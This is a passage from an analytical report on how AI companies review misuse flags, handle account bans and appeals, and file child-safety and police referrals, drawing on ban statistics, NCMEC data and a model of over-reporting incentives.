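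The evidence for rotating reviewers between tasks is more indirect. If wandering attention causes many misses, changing tasks might help reviewers refocus. Rotation could also provide the bursts of common targets that worked in Wolfe's experiments, for example by having reviewers spend an hour on a queue with higher precision. Chen and Howe report that the effect of a burst wears off over a few dozen trials. If that result applies to conversations at all, the effect might last about a day for someone who reads 36 conversations a day.

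Hiding the classifier's score should make it harder for reviewers to defer to it, but it also removes useful information if the score is well calibrated. Reviewers would still know from the flag that something looked suspicious. As a compromise, they could record a first judgement before seeing the score. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* cites a long-term study of security analysts, which recommends that AI tools present evidence instead of recommendations. In misuse review, that could mean highlighting the suspicious passages without suggesting a verdict.

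Specialist queues let reviewers learn one policy well and see that type of misuse more often, but they make cases wait longer. If the company divided its 80 reviewers into eight queues of ten, the average wait at 95% utilisation would rise from under two minutes to about 17. A burst of cases in one queue would also leave specialists in the others idle unless some of them could help. Urgent, difficult harms probably justify separate specialists, while the rest can share a queue.

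AI-written summaries could save the most staff time. If they cut the average review from ten minutes to four, the cascade would need about 120 reviewers instead of 300. But checking a summary against the original takes extra effort, and Beck and colleagues' experiment suggests that people correct fewer machine errors when correcting them takes more work. The company could test this by planting cases whose summaries omit the decisive passage and counting how often reviewers find it.

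### The toll on reviewers

Reviewing harmful material can also damage reviewers' health. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators who worked for international contractors, then followed a separate US group for three months. Across the two groups of moderators, about 26% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and 42% to 48.5% scored above the cut-off for probable depression. In clinical interviews, US moderators were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder as data labellers and technology support workers. That comparison involved only 45 people, so the ratio is very uncertain.

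Many of these moderators reviewed graphic images and videos, so people who review mostly written conversations may face different risks. The international survey also relied on volunteers, who may be more or less distressed than their colleagues.

Frequent negative thoughts, ongoing stress and avoidant coping predicted more severe PTSD and depression, including three months later. Moderators who rated their workplace culture as worse also had more severe depression. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that both working conditions and the amount of distressing material matter. They suggest limits on daily exposure, supportive teams, training in coping skills and interfaces that reduce intrusive memories. Their study found associations but did not test any of these measures. An earlier survey they cite found more distress among people with more exposure, which supports a daily limit.

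Software can also reduce exposure within a case. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes a tool that alters the text of hate speech to protect moderators' wellbeing. As with summaries, misuse reviewers would still need easy access to the original wording.

Better classifiers could make the work more distressing. A reviewer who reads 36 cases a day sees about three real cases of misuse at 8% precision and 18 at 50%. Any planted cases that contained realistic abuse would add to this exposure. A company that improves precision may therefore need to shorten shifts or lower daily quotas, which uses up some of the time saved.

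### When more flags lead to fewer catches

In the bell-curve example, lowering the threshold so that the false-positive rate rises from 0.01% to 0.1% increases the real cases sent to reviewers from 743 to 900 a day, but it also increases total flags from about 10,700 to 100,900. Suppose reviewers miss real cases as often as the participants in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment who could not correct their answers. Those participants missed 19% of targets at 10% prevalence, which is fairly close to the prevalence in the shorter queue, and 31% at 2% prevalence, the closest available figure for the longer queue.

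| False-positive rate | Reviewers | Cases they read | Real cases read | Real cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 300 | All | 743 | 602 |
| 0.1% | 2,800 | All | 900 | 621 |
| 0.1% | 300 | First to arrive | 96 | 66 |
| 0.1% | 300 | Highest scores | 743 | 602 |

With enough staff to read everything, the lower threshold catches 19 more cases than the higher one but requires 2,500 more reviewers. If reviewers missed more than a third of real cases at the lower precision, instead of 31%, the lower threshold would catch fewer cases than the higher one.

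If the original staff read flagged conversations in the order they arrive, the number of real cases they catch falls by almost 90%, because most real cases never reach a reviewer. Reading the highest-scoring conversations first avoids this loss, but the extra 90,000 flags then add nothing except stored conversations. If the team tried to read all 100,900 flags, they would have 64 seconds for each conversation, and would have to recognise more than two-thirds of the real cases at that speed to match what they caught at the higher threshold.

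## Account bans and appeals as evidence of error

Outsiders can see some of a company's review mistakes if it publishes the results of appeals, though they can't plant known cases in its review queue. Every six months, Anthropic reports how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received and how many bans it overturned. The percentages below are calculated from its rounded totals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturns as a share of appeals | Overturns as a share of bans |
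|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals of bans rose almost 25-fold. Appeals grew about as fast as bans but succeeded about three times as often. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or it may have become more willing to reverse its decisions. A single faulty rule could also have caused many wrongful bans that staff later reversed together.

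Even the success rate is uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't publish how many appeals were still undecided at the end of June 2026. If a quarter of the 398,000 appeals were still undecided, 14% of the decided ones had succeeded. Some users may also have appealed more than once. If everyone who appealed did so twice, about 21% of them got their accounts back.

The figures attracted angry coverage in October. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, pointed out that nine in ten appeals had failed and concluded that appealing was almost useless. But a low success rate can result from accurate bans as well as from careless appeal reviews. If nine in ten of the people who appealed had broken the rules, even a perfect appeals process would have rejected nine in ten.

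### Estimating the number of wrongful bans

The 42,000 overturned bans are a rough minimum for the number of wrongful bans in the first half of 2026. The minimum is rough partly because a company may reverse a ban that was reasonable at the time. For example, it might ban an account that a thief was using for fraud, then return the account to its owner.

Applying the 10.6% success rate to all 11.4 million bans would give about 1.2 million wrongful ones. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because people who appeal may differ from people who don't. Statisticians call this problem selection bias. Its effect depends on how likely wrongly banned users are to appeal. Let W be the number of wrongful bans, a the share of them that users appeal, and s the share of those appeals that succeed. If Anthropic overturns only wrongful bans, then:

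W = overturns / (a × s)

The table applies this formula to the 42,000 overturns.

| Share of wrongful bans that users appeal | Wrongful bans if all of those appeals succeed | Wrongful bans if half succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42,000 | 84,000 |
| 50% | 84,000 | 168,000 |
| 20% | 210,000 | 420,000 |
| 10% | 420,000 | 840,000 |
| 3.5% (the average for all bans) | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |

Wrongly banned users probably appeal more often than average. Someone who has lost months of work has a strong reason to appeal, while someone who runs 500 automated accounts may open new ones instead. That would put the true number below 1.2 million. But it could also be higher, because an innocent person with a free account may switch to another chatbot instead of appealing, and some deserving appeals probably fail.

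The precision of Anthropic's bans was 99.6% if 42,000 of them were wrongful, and 89% if 1.2 million were. Anthropic could narrow this range by having staff re-examine a random sample of bans, whether or not the users had appealed. Checking 1,000 bans at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours. If staff found 50 wrongful bans in that sample, the share of all bans that were wrongful would probably be between 4% and 6.5%, although reviewers would disagree about some cases.

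### What the bans were for

Many of the bans may not have involved serious misuse. Anthropic's first two half-yearly reports mention only violations of its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. The report for the second half of 2025 also mentions Anthropic's consumer terms, commercial terms and policy on supported regions, so the later totals may include kinds of bans that the earlier ones left out. The change in wording doesn't explain the jump in 2026, because the reports before and after the jump both use the wider description.

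Anthropic has not broken down the bans by reason or explained why they rose. In its filing to sell shares to the public, dated 26 October 2026, it estimated that customers who broke its rules had provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). It also reported that in August and September it had expanded its systems for detecting violations and restricting accounts, which was too late to affect the figures for January to June.

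According to the filing, some users may also return through replacement accounts. One person could therefore account for many bans, and the total could grow even if the number of people breaking the rules did not. Better detection, more users or more automated sign-ups could also have raised the total, but Anthropic has not published the data needed to separate these causes.

Anthropic describes its most serious cases separately in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in areas such as cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic chose them as its most notable and novel cases and cautions that they "aren't typical misuse", so they don't show what share of the 11.4 million bans involved serious harm.

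### How many bans people could have reviewed

Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken the 1.9 million hours mentioned at the start. A reviewer who works five days a week, with six productive hours a day as in the earlier staffing example, has about 780 hours in half a year. The table compares the staff needed for fully reviewing every ban with the staff needed for three lighter workloads.

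| What people review | Hours in half a year | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every banned account, for ten minutes | 1,900,000 | 2,400 |
| Every banned account, for 36 seconds | 114,000 | 150 |
| Every group of 100 linked accounts, for ten minutes | 19,000 | 24 |
| Every appeal, for ten minutes | 66,000 | 85 |

The first row suggests that software made most of the decisions, or at least that nobody read each account's history before banning it. This fits Anthropic's early description of its enforcement work, in which staff review edge cases and audit the automated systems. A small team could still have approved bans in bulk or spent only seconds on each one.

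Automation does not show that the bans were wrong either. Software can apply a simple rule, such as a limit on the number of accounts per phone number, more consistently than a person can. Judging whether a novelist is planning an attack is much harder to automate. The accuracy of automated bans therefore depends on the reasons for them, which Anthropic has not published.

Reviewing every appeal would take far fewer people than reviewing every ban. Anthropic tells banned users to log in and fill out a form, after which its Safeguards team can investigate further. The company does not promise that a person will read every appeal. Even if someone did, only users who appealed would benefit.

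### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has no totals for bans, appeals or overturns, so readers can't use it to repeat even the rough calculation for Anthropic. For January to June 2026, it lists 620 government requests for non-content user data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. It also covers child-safety reports, and it links to OpenAI's filings under the EU's Digital Services Act.

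Anthropic's transparency page provides more evidence about wrongful bans than OpenAI's does. This doesn't mean Anthropic makes more mistakes, and publishing the figures exposes it to criticism that a less open company would avoid.

Comparing overturn rates would be difficult even if both companies published them. A company that rejected every appeal would report a rate of zero, while one that investigated appeals thoroughly and corrected its mistakes would look worse. One company might also count automated sign-ups that it blocked within minutes, which would add many bans but few appeals and make its overturn rate per ban look very low.

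Ban and appeal totals would be more useful if companies broke them down by the reason for the ban, because the error rate for spam bans is a poor guide to the error rate for bans over suspected violence. It would also help to know how many bans a person had reviewed before they took effect, how many appeals were still waiting and how long decisions took. A company could publish all of this without revealing its thresholds or the signals it uses to detect misuse.

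### Complaints about unexplained bans

Users' complaints include details missing from the totals, but they can't show how common mistakes are. People who broke the rules have a reason to deny it, and people who accept a ban rarely post about it. Companies often decline to discuss individual cases in public, so outsiders usually hear only the user's side.

On 8 November 2026, many ChatGPT users reported that OpenAI had disabled their accounts without warning. Some were paying $200 a month, and some lost access to chat histories and work materials, according to *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news site 每经网. OpenAI's support account replied that it could not handle appeals on a public forum because they involve account information. It directed users to the appeal link in their ban notice or to an online form, but it did not explain the bans. OpenAI had not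 published the total number of disabled accounts.

*突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, says that many of the banned accounts had reportedly been involved in sharing or reselling access. Other users, including some who used the free version only to read research papers, said they had done neither. The article presents several possible causes as speculation, including a campaign against resellers and new limits on the number of paid accounts per device or payment card.

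Users who aren't given a reason for a ban tend to look for one themselves. In *Switching subscription plans can lead to account bans*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes appealing several times without a reply and then receiving notice of a permanent ban. The user had compared notes with other banned users and suspected a link to subscription changes, because they had all changed plans in June. To test this, the user would also need to know how many people changed plans and kept their accounts.

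Google's customers have made similar complaints. *$250/mo Ultra Subscriber Banned Without Warning*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a ban explained only by a message that the service was disabled for a violation of the terms of service. A company may withhold details because they would help misusers avoid detection, but innocent users who don't know what they are accused of can't easily supply the evidence that would clear them. Unexplained bans therefore probably make deserving appeals less likely to succeed, which would make overturned bans a less complete count of mistakes.

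Nationality and location can also make bans harder to interpret. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports complaints from Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, that Anthropic suspended their Claude accounts after identity checks. Anthropic says it uses the checks for security and compliance, but it has not addressed these complaints or confirmed that nationality was the reason. Even if Anthropic's rules required the suspensions, the suspensions would not be evidence that these users had misused Claude.

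### When one decision affects many accounts

Some bans affect a whole organisation. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an April 2026 forum post by alpinisme, describes how about 70 people at an agricultural technology company lost access to Claude on the same day. The emails looked like individual bans, so alpinisme first searched their own recent activity for a cause. The company's account administrators had received no warning, and the only way to appeal was an online form.

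The post doesn't establish whether the ban was a mistake, but it illustrates a problem with counting. A single error could wrongly ban 70 colleagues but lead to only one appeal, filed by their employer. If the appeal succeeds, the company could record either one overturn or 70.

A technical fault can affect many more people. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a support reply mentions a mass suspension in mid-2026 and a "broader fix", and says OpenAI's status updates had reported the affected accounts as resolved. The user who started the thread had lost access a day before the mass suspension, and the reply says a specialised team reviewed that case manually. If a company restores accounts after a fault without waiting for appeals, its published overturn figures may omit some known mistakes.

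The speed of correction also varies. According to 机器之心, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" because of reverse engineering, which means taking software apart to learn how it works. OpenAI restored the account after 11 days, apologised and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering. According to dev.ua's *Anthropic temporarily bans OpenClaw creator from accessing Claude*, Anthropic suspended the account of Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw, for "suspicious" activity and reinstated it a few hours later, after a post about the suspension went viral. The publicity may not have caused the reversal, but most users could not attract that much attention to an appeal.

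A wrongful ban does less damage if the user can still retrieve their work. Anthropic lets people with individual accounts export their data after a ban for violating the Usage Policy. The same option would have helped with one of the main complaints from ChatGPT users in November.

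## Reports to child-protection bodies and police

When an AI company finds signs that a child is being abused at home or that someone is planning an attack, it may report what it found to a child-protection body or the police as well as banning the account. A ban ends the user's access to the model, but it does not help the child or the target of the attack. The organization that receives the report has a backlog and too few staff, and it usually knows less about the case than the company does.

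### The queue at NCMEC

US companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material, online enticement of children and child sex trafficking to the CyberTipline when they become aware of it on their services. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) operates the CyberTipline. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for the year, all but about 170,000 of them from companies. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, to law enforcement because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger.

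Spending ten minutes on every report would take about 2,300 full-time analysts, so NCMEC also reviews them in layers. Staff label images and videos by content and by the children's apparent age, and software then recognises the same files when companies report them again. Only 48% of the 29.4 million images and 28% of the 26.3 million videos that companies submitted in 2025 were unique. Images of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Automatic matching spares analysts from seeing this material repeatedly and leaves them more time for new files, which may show ongoing abuse.

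NCMEC also sorts reports by how useful they are to the police. A "referral" contains enough information for law enforcement, usually details of the user, the imagery and a possible location. An "informational" report contains too little, or concerns viral imagery that many people have already reported. An informational label therefore doesn't always mean that the company did a poor job.

NCMEC's published totals of more than 18.8 million referrals and more than 4.5 million informational reports add up to 23.3 million, 2 million more than the 21.3 million reports it received, probably because some reports were counted more than once. On a page about differences between its datasets, NCMEC explains that a report relevant to several jurisdictions appears in each one's total, so a report about a suspect in Brazil and a victim in Portugal would count twice. NCMEC does not say that this accounts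 for the gap, but an average of 1.09 jurisdictions per report would be enough to explain it. Dividing 18.8 million by 21.3 million would therefore overstate the share of reports that were useful.

More than 10% of the reports from companies, or over 2.1 million, contained too little information for NCMEC to determine where the offence took place. US federal agencies can still see these reports, but NCMEC cannot send them to the police force with jurisdiction. Amazon AI Services, the account through which Amazon reports material found in data for its AI projects, filed 1.1 million reports without a location, which may be about half of the 2.1 million.

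### What "AI-related" reports contain

NCMEC received 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024 and 4,700 in 2023. The breakdown in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* does not show a matching rise in AI-generated abuse images.

| What the reports concerned | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training data, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material in other training data | over 12,000 |
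| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to an abuse file, with no prompt in the report | over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | over 3,000 |
| AI involved in some unknown way | over 133,000 |

About an eighth of the reports clearly describe misuse by users. In another 133,000, the company indicated that AI was involved but gave too little detail for NCMEC to tell how.

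Amazon's reports concerned images and videos from the public web that it planned to use for training AI models, not the users of those models. Before training, the company compared the files with hashes of known abuse material. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, quotes a spokesperson who said that Amazon used "an over-inclusive threshold" and expected many false positives. A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning training data, because wrongly discarding an innocent image does almost no harm. But Amazon also sent the same matches to NCMEC, where each false positive became a report of a possible crime.

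Amazon later had people check the matches. Amazon (2026) reported in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, that only 4,376 of the 1,098,047 items were abuse material. The other 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports. The original reports' precision of 0.4% was less than half that of the single classifier in the running example. At 36 seconds per item, checking every item before filing would have taken about 11,000 hours, or a year's work for seven people.

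NCMEC could not have discovered the false positives by itself. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn relays NCMEC's reply that the reports contained neither the file nor its hash value. NCMEC said it learned of the false positives only in January 2026, in the week before Bloomberg published its story.

The reporting form had one checkbox labelled "Generative AI", which a company could tick for an AI-made image, a text prompt or a real photograph found in training data. NCMEC had disclosed 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of 2025, and news coverage presented them as a surge in AI-generated images. Pfefferkorn points out that 380,000 came from Amazon and that none of those involved AI-generated material. For about six months, the public and lawmakers greatly overestimated the problem. Companies also left many AI-generated files unmarked.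 Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 reported files as AI-generated, while companies had marked only about 11,000.

Amazon's consumer photo service, by contrast, has people verify hash matches. In 2025, Amazon reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts on the service. Because these reports are linked to accounts, they give the police a starting point for an investigation.

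### Reports from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI filed 947 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, 79 times as many. The latest figure on its *Trust & transparency* page, for the first half of 2026, is 126,597, a further rise of 69%. The increase does not measure growth in abuse, because more users, new ways to upload images and better detection could all have contributed to it.

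The number of reports also differs from the number of offenders. OpenAI explains in its report for early 2025 that it may file several reports about one user or image. It also files supplements, which count as additional reports, when it has more to add about an especially serious case, such as continuing abuse of a child. A company that follows up its worst cases carefully can therefore appear to have more of them.

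Anthropic filed 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) groups them by how the company found the material.

| Detection method | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the hash of known material | 12,614 | 83.7% |
| Classifier for new material | 2,018 | 13.4% |
| Other, such as grooming, trafficking or imminent risk to a minor | 193 | 1.3% |
| Not explained | 254 | 1.7% |

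The last row is the difference between the published total and the sum of the three categories. The split is useful because the categories probably differ in urgency. An image with a known hash may be decades old, while a new one may show a child nobody has identified yet. The 193 reports in the smallest category may include some of the most urgent cases, so total volume is a poor guide to how much a company's reporting protects children.

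OpenAI publishes no such split, and its larger total is weak evidence that its models attract more abuse than Anthropic's, because the companies differ in how many people use their products and in what users can do with images. Neither company publishes the share of its reports that NCMEC classed as referrals. NCMEC lists companies that made at least 100 reports in 2025 and left out the information needed to locate the offence in more than half of them. The list includes Amazon AI Services, xAI, the image-generation company Invoke AI and Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots. OpenAI is not on the list, so at least half of its reports probably contained enough information to locate the offence.

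### What police need from a report

The most thorough study of why many reports are not actionable is a 2024 report by the Stanford Internet Observatory, based on interviews with 66 people at technology companies, law enforcement agencies, NCMEC and civil society groups. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a summary of that report, the most useful details are:

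- information about the suspect, especially the internet (IP) address used for the upload
- information about the victim, including a location
- the file or chat itself, since a hash alone is not enough
- the time of the incident, and what the company means by that time.

Companies often have these details but leave the fields empty. Executives may not want to assign engineers to the reporting software, and experienced staff leave without writing down what they knew. Small platforms that seldom file reports may not know what the police need.

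NCMEC's legal status limits what it can do about this. *Testimony of Staca Shehan* (Shehan, 2026), a statement to the Senate by an NCMEC vice president, describes the organisation as a private nonprofit, but a federal appeals court held in 2016 that it is a governmental entity or agent. That makes it subject to the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. If NCMEC told companies what to look for, a court might treat their voluntary scanning as a warrantless government search and exclude the evidence. NCMEC is therefore wary of putting best practices in writing, and the Stanford researchers recommend that another organisation publish the list of essential fields.

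Human review by the company became more valuable in 2021, when another federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file unless someone at the company viewed it first. Other courts accept a hash match in place of that viewing. Where the law is unsettled, a cautious officer gets a warrant. NCMEC cannot open unviewed files either, so a fully automated report may reach the police without anyone having looked at the file.

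An AI company would need little staff time to view each file before reporting it. OpenAI reported 126,226 pieces of content in the first half of 2026. Two people could have viewed them all at 36 seconds each, and about 27 people could have done so at ten minutes each. The company would also need to view files that were falsely flagged and never reported, and limits on exposure to distressing images would increase the number of reviewers needed. Psychological harm to reviewers is a valid reason to automate hash matches, but automation passes some of the work, including some of the viewing, to police officers.

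*Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) describes an imagined morning for a detective with eight new reports. Two look the same because each concerns someone who posted a single old image of a child who is now an adult. One uploader may never offend again while the other is abusing a child at home, but the detective cannot tell from the reports which is which. Another report concerns a suspect whom the detective has already referred to local police under a slightly different username. Three more contain the same well-known meme, which is illegal to share but does not involve a child in need of rescue. The detective spends 15 minutes closing those three, then obtains a warrant to open an unviewed file and finds the same meme.

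If the companies had ticked a box marked "Potential Meme", the detective could have skipped those reports. Grossman and colleagues at Stanford conclude that high volume is a smaller problem than the difficulty of telling urgent reports from trivial ones. They also found that companies that file many reports do not necessarily file good ones. AI companies have the same problem ranking their own flags, but the detective has no scores and can't look up the rest of the account.

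Meta's experience suggests that when a classifier, rather than a known image, prompts a report, an AI company should explain the classifier's judgement and include the evidence for it. A judge needs to see that evidence, although a high score alone may persuade the company's own reviewers, who know the classifier's record. Meta uses a classifier to estimate whether people who claim to be adults are really minors. The police told Meta that its reports did not explain this judgement well enough for a judge to authorise a request for records. In a reply to Grassley, Meta (2026) wrote that it had rewritten the explanation and now includes at least 30 messages of conversation in text-based reports.

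Faults can also lie with the body that receives the reports. Meta and NCMEC had agreed that certain low-priority reports about sexualised conversations should not go directly to the regional task forces that investigate crimes against children. Meta wrote that a coding error at NCMEC sent them there anyway, and that fixing it cut the reports that task forces received about matters other than abuse images by about 45%. If so, the reduction required no change in detection.

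NCMEC faulted Meta for failing to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts on 11 occasions. Meta replied that NCMEC had asked it to escalate only the most urgent cases. Both statements can be true, because any threshold strict enough to keep an urgent queue short will leave out some children who needed help.

### The "crying wolf" model

Poor reports may also be a rational response to the law. US law penalises companies that knowingly fail to report abuse material but has no comparable penalty for reporting too much. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) analyses a similar imbalance in banking. Banks must report transfers that look like money laundering, and the US authorities fine them for missed cases but not for false alarms. The paper's model follows one transfer through five steps.

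1. The transfer is money laundering with probability α, and otherwise legitimate.
2. The bank pays to monitor it and receives a high or low signal, which is right with probability δ. A high signal suggests laundering.
3. The bank decides whether to file a report. It cannot convey everything it knows, so the government learns only whether a report exists.
4. The government decides how hard to investigate, which sets its chance of discovering the truth.
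5. If the government proves laundering in a transfer that the bank did not report, the bank pays a fine, F.

The signal changes the probability of laundering in the same way that a flag changes the probability of misuse:

after a high signal: β₁ = αδ / (αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ))

after a low signal: β₀ = α(1 − δ) / (α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ)

If 1% of transfers are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time, the probability of laundering, β, is 8.3% after a high signal and 0.11% after a low one. The government uncovers the truth about an unreported transfer with probability I and fines the bank F if it was laundering. Staying silent therefore costs the bank βIF on average, so it files a report when βIF exceeds the filing cost, c. With invented values of 5% for I and $10 for c, the bank's behaviour depends on the fine as follows.

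| Fine | What the bank reports | Chance that a reported transfer is laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Below $2,400 | Nothing | No reports |
| $2,400 to $178,400 | Transfers with a high signal | 8.3% |
| Above $178,400 | Every transfer | 1% |

A moderate fine makes the bank share what it knows, but an excessive one makes it report every transfer. A reported transfer then has the same 1% chance of being criminal as one picked at random, so the report carries no information. The bank still monitors transfers as well as before, but the government no longer benefits from it.

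Takáts proposes lower fines and, if necessary, a fee for each report. In the example, a $90 fee would raise the cost of filing to $100 and both limits tenfold. A bank that faced a $500,000 fine would then report only transfers with a high signal, instead of every transfer. The model also implies that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. A government investigates more harmful crimes more thoroughly and is therefore more likely to catch an unreported case, so the same fine puts more pressure on the bank. Doubling I to 10% would halve both limits.

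The evidence for the model is mixed. Takáts notes that US fines and reports both rose while prosecutions for money laundering fell, even though estimates of the amount laundered were stable. Prosecutions can fall for other reasons, so the pattern is only suggestive. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses better data, with detailed records of each report's quality, to compare Italian banks' reports before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections increased reporting, especially when some form of intervention followed. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, so pressure can also increase the number of useful reports.

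The bank in the model can only report or stay silent, but a company making a child-safety report can send NCMEC the file, the chat, the user's details and an explanation. It can therefore make the worst hundred reports stand out even if it files a million. Amazon's reports had no file, hash or suspect, so they were close to the yes-or-no signal in the model. Amazon said it used a loose threshold to avoid missing anything and did not mention fear of penalties, so the example illustrates the loss of information better than it illustrates the motive.

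The model also shows that a false alarm burdens the recipient more than the sender, because an automated report takes almost no effort to send, but an analyst or officer has to spend time on it. In the cost rule for setting thresholds, c should include that time. A company that considers only its own burden will send too many reports with too little explanation.

### Pressure for better reports in 2026

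In April 2026 Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies that together filed 81% of the CyberTipline's reports in 2025. The table combines information from two Senate Judiciary Committee publications. *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises NCMEC's criticisms, and *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* reports the changes that NCMEC described in August. The table leaves out Snapchat and Roblox, which had similar problems.

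| Company | Reports in 2025 | Main problems | Changes by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | nearly 11 million | Duplicates, and many enticement reports that police could not pursue | More notes on context, and a fix for one source of duplicates |
| TikTok | over 3.6 million | Routine reports of content unrelated to child exploitation | Far fewer such reports |
| Amazon AI Services | over 1.1 million | No location or suspect in any report | Human review before filing, with web addresses and files included |
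| Discord | nearly 490,000 | Missing locations and accounts, and unrelated adult or gory content | More user details and less unrelated content |
| xAI | over 135,000 | More than 90% not actionable at first | Old reports resubmitted with user and location details |
| Grindr | over 111,000 | Only 4% with any location | Locations included more often, and some old reports resubmitted |

Some companies overloaded NCMEC with irrelevant material, and others sent plausible cases that nobody could trace. Raising the reporting threshold would reduce irrelevant reports like TikTok's, but it would not supply the locations missing from Grindr's. The Washington Times (2026) reports that investigators closed 28% of Facebook's reports and 36% of Instagram's because the reports lacked the information needed to open a case.

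Some of the improvements that the committee credits to the inquiry began before it. NCMEC criticized xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, in late 2025. In xAI's reply to Grassley, Fernández (2026) wrote that the company had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users by 10 January 2026, three months before the inquiry opened. It also rebuilt its software so that every report in 2026 would include fuller data, such as names, email addresses and IP addresses where available. NCMEC's annual report also mentions significant improvements at Amazon AI Services, Grindr and xAI in the early months of 2026. Direct feedback, bad publicity and the inquiry probably all contributed.

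xAI's experience also suggests that detail need not fall as volume rises. It filed more than 127,000 reports between January and 22 April 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025, although some of these may have been resubmissions. Once the software fills in the right fields, the extra detail costs little per report.

Most of the published changes concern the contents of reports and do not show whether police found more victims or arrested more offenders. The Stanford researchers recommended that NCMEC and the task forces work with outside researchers to study the link between reports and these outcomes, which would show companies which kinds of report lead to a rescue.

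Companies can also batch related reports. Meta groups viral images and memes into a single report, which contributed to a large fall in its total in 2024. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire, Prompts Improved Reporting*, Discord now combines its reports in 12-hour batches. Batching lowers a company's report count without reducing the information it sends. If an account uploaded 40 images to an AI company's service, a task force would find one report easier to investigate than 40, unless waiting for a full batch delayed an urgent case.

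### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to call the police

No central system like the CyberTipline collects reports of planned violence. OpenAI uses its own criteria to decide whether to tell law enforcement. It has to judge what a person may do next, which is harder than recognising an illegal image.

In February 2026 a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI had flagged and banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in 2025 but had not told the police. The automated checks had detected something, so if there was a failure, it came at the last stage, when OpenAI decided whether to contact the police. OpenAI said after the attack that it had considered a referral, but the account's activity had not met its standard at the time, which required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

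Banning a person without referring the case to the authorities stops them from using the model to plan an attack, but it also means the company can no longer see what they are thinking. If the danger is real, it continues unobserved, and the company may be the only organisation that saw the warning.

OpenAI's decision not to report the account to the police looks simpler in hindsight than it was. The public knows about one banned account whose owner went on to kill, but not how many other people OpenAI banned for similar conversations or how many of them never hurt anyone. If there were 1,000 such accounts, a rule that required OpenAI to report this one would probably have required it to report hundreds of others. A report also might not have prevented the attack, because the police might already have known of the person or found no grounds to act.

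OpenAI's policy of April 2026 still refers to an "imminent and credible" risk, but OpenAI now describes its criteria as flexible, because a user may be dangerous without explicitly discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. In the opening example, a user who complained about an employer and asked about door locks could meet the revised criteria without naming a date. The change allows referrals on weaker evidence, which should catch more real plans but also bring the police to more people who had no plan to attack anyone.

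### How many referrals, and how many were right

OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or slightly more than two a day. In a period of the same length in early 2026, it sent NCMEC about 63,000 reports. Staff can write two referrals a day individually and explain why they are worried, but nobody can do that for hundreds of child-safety reports a day.

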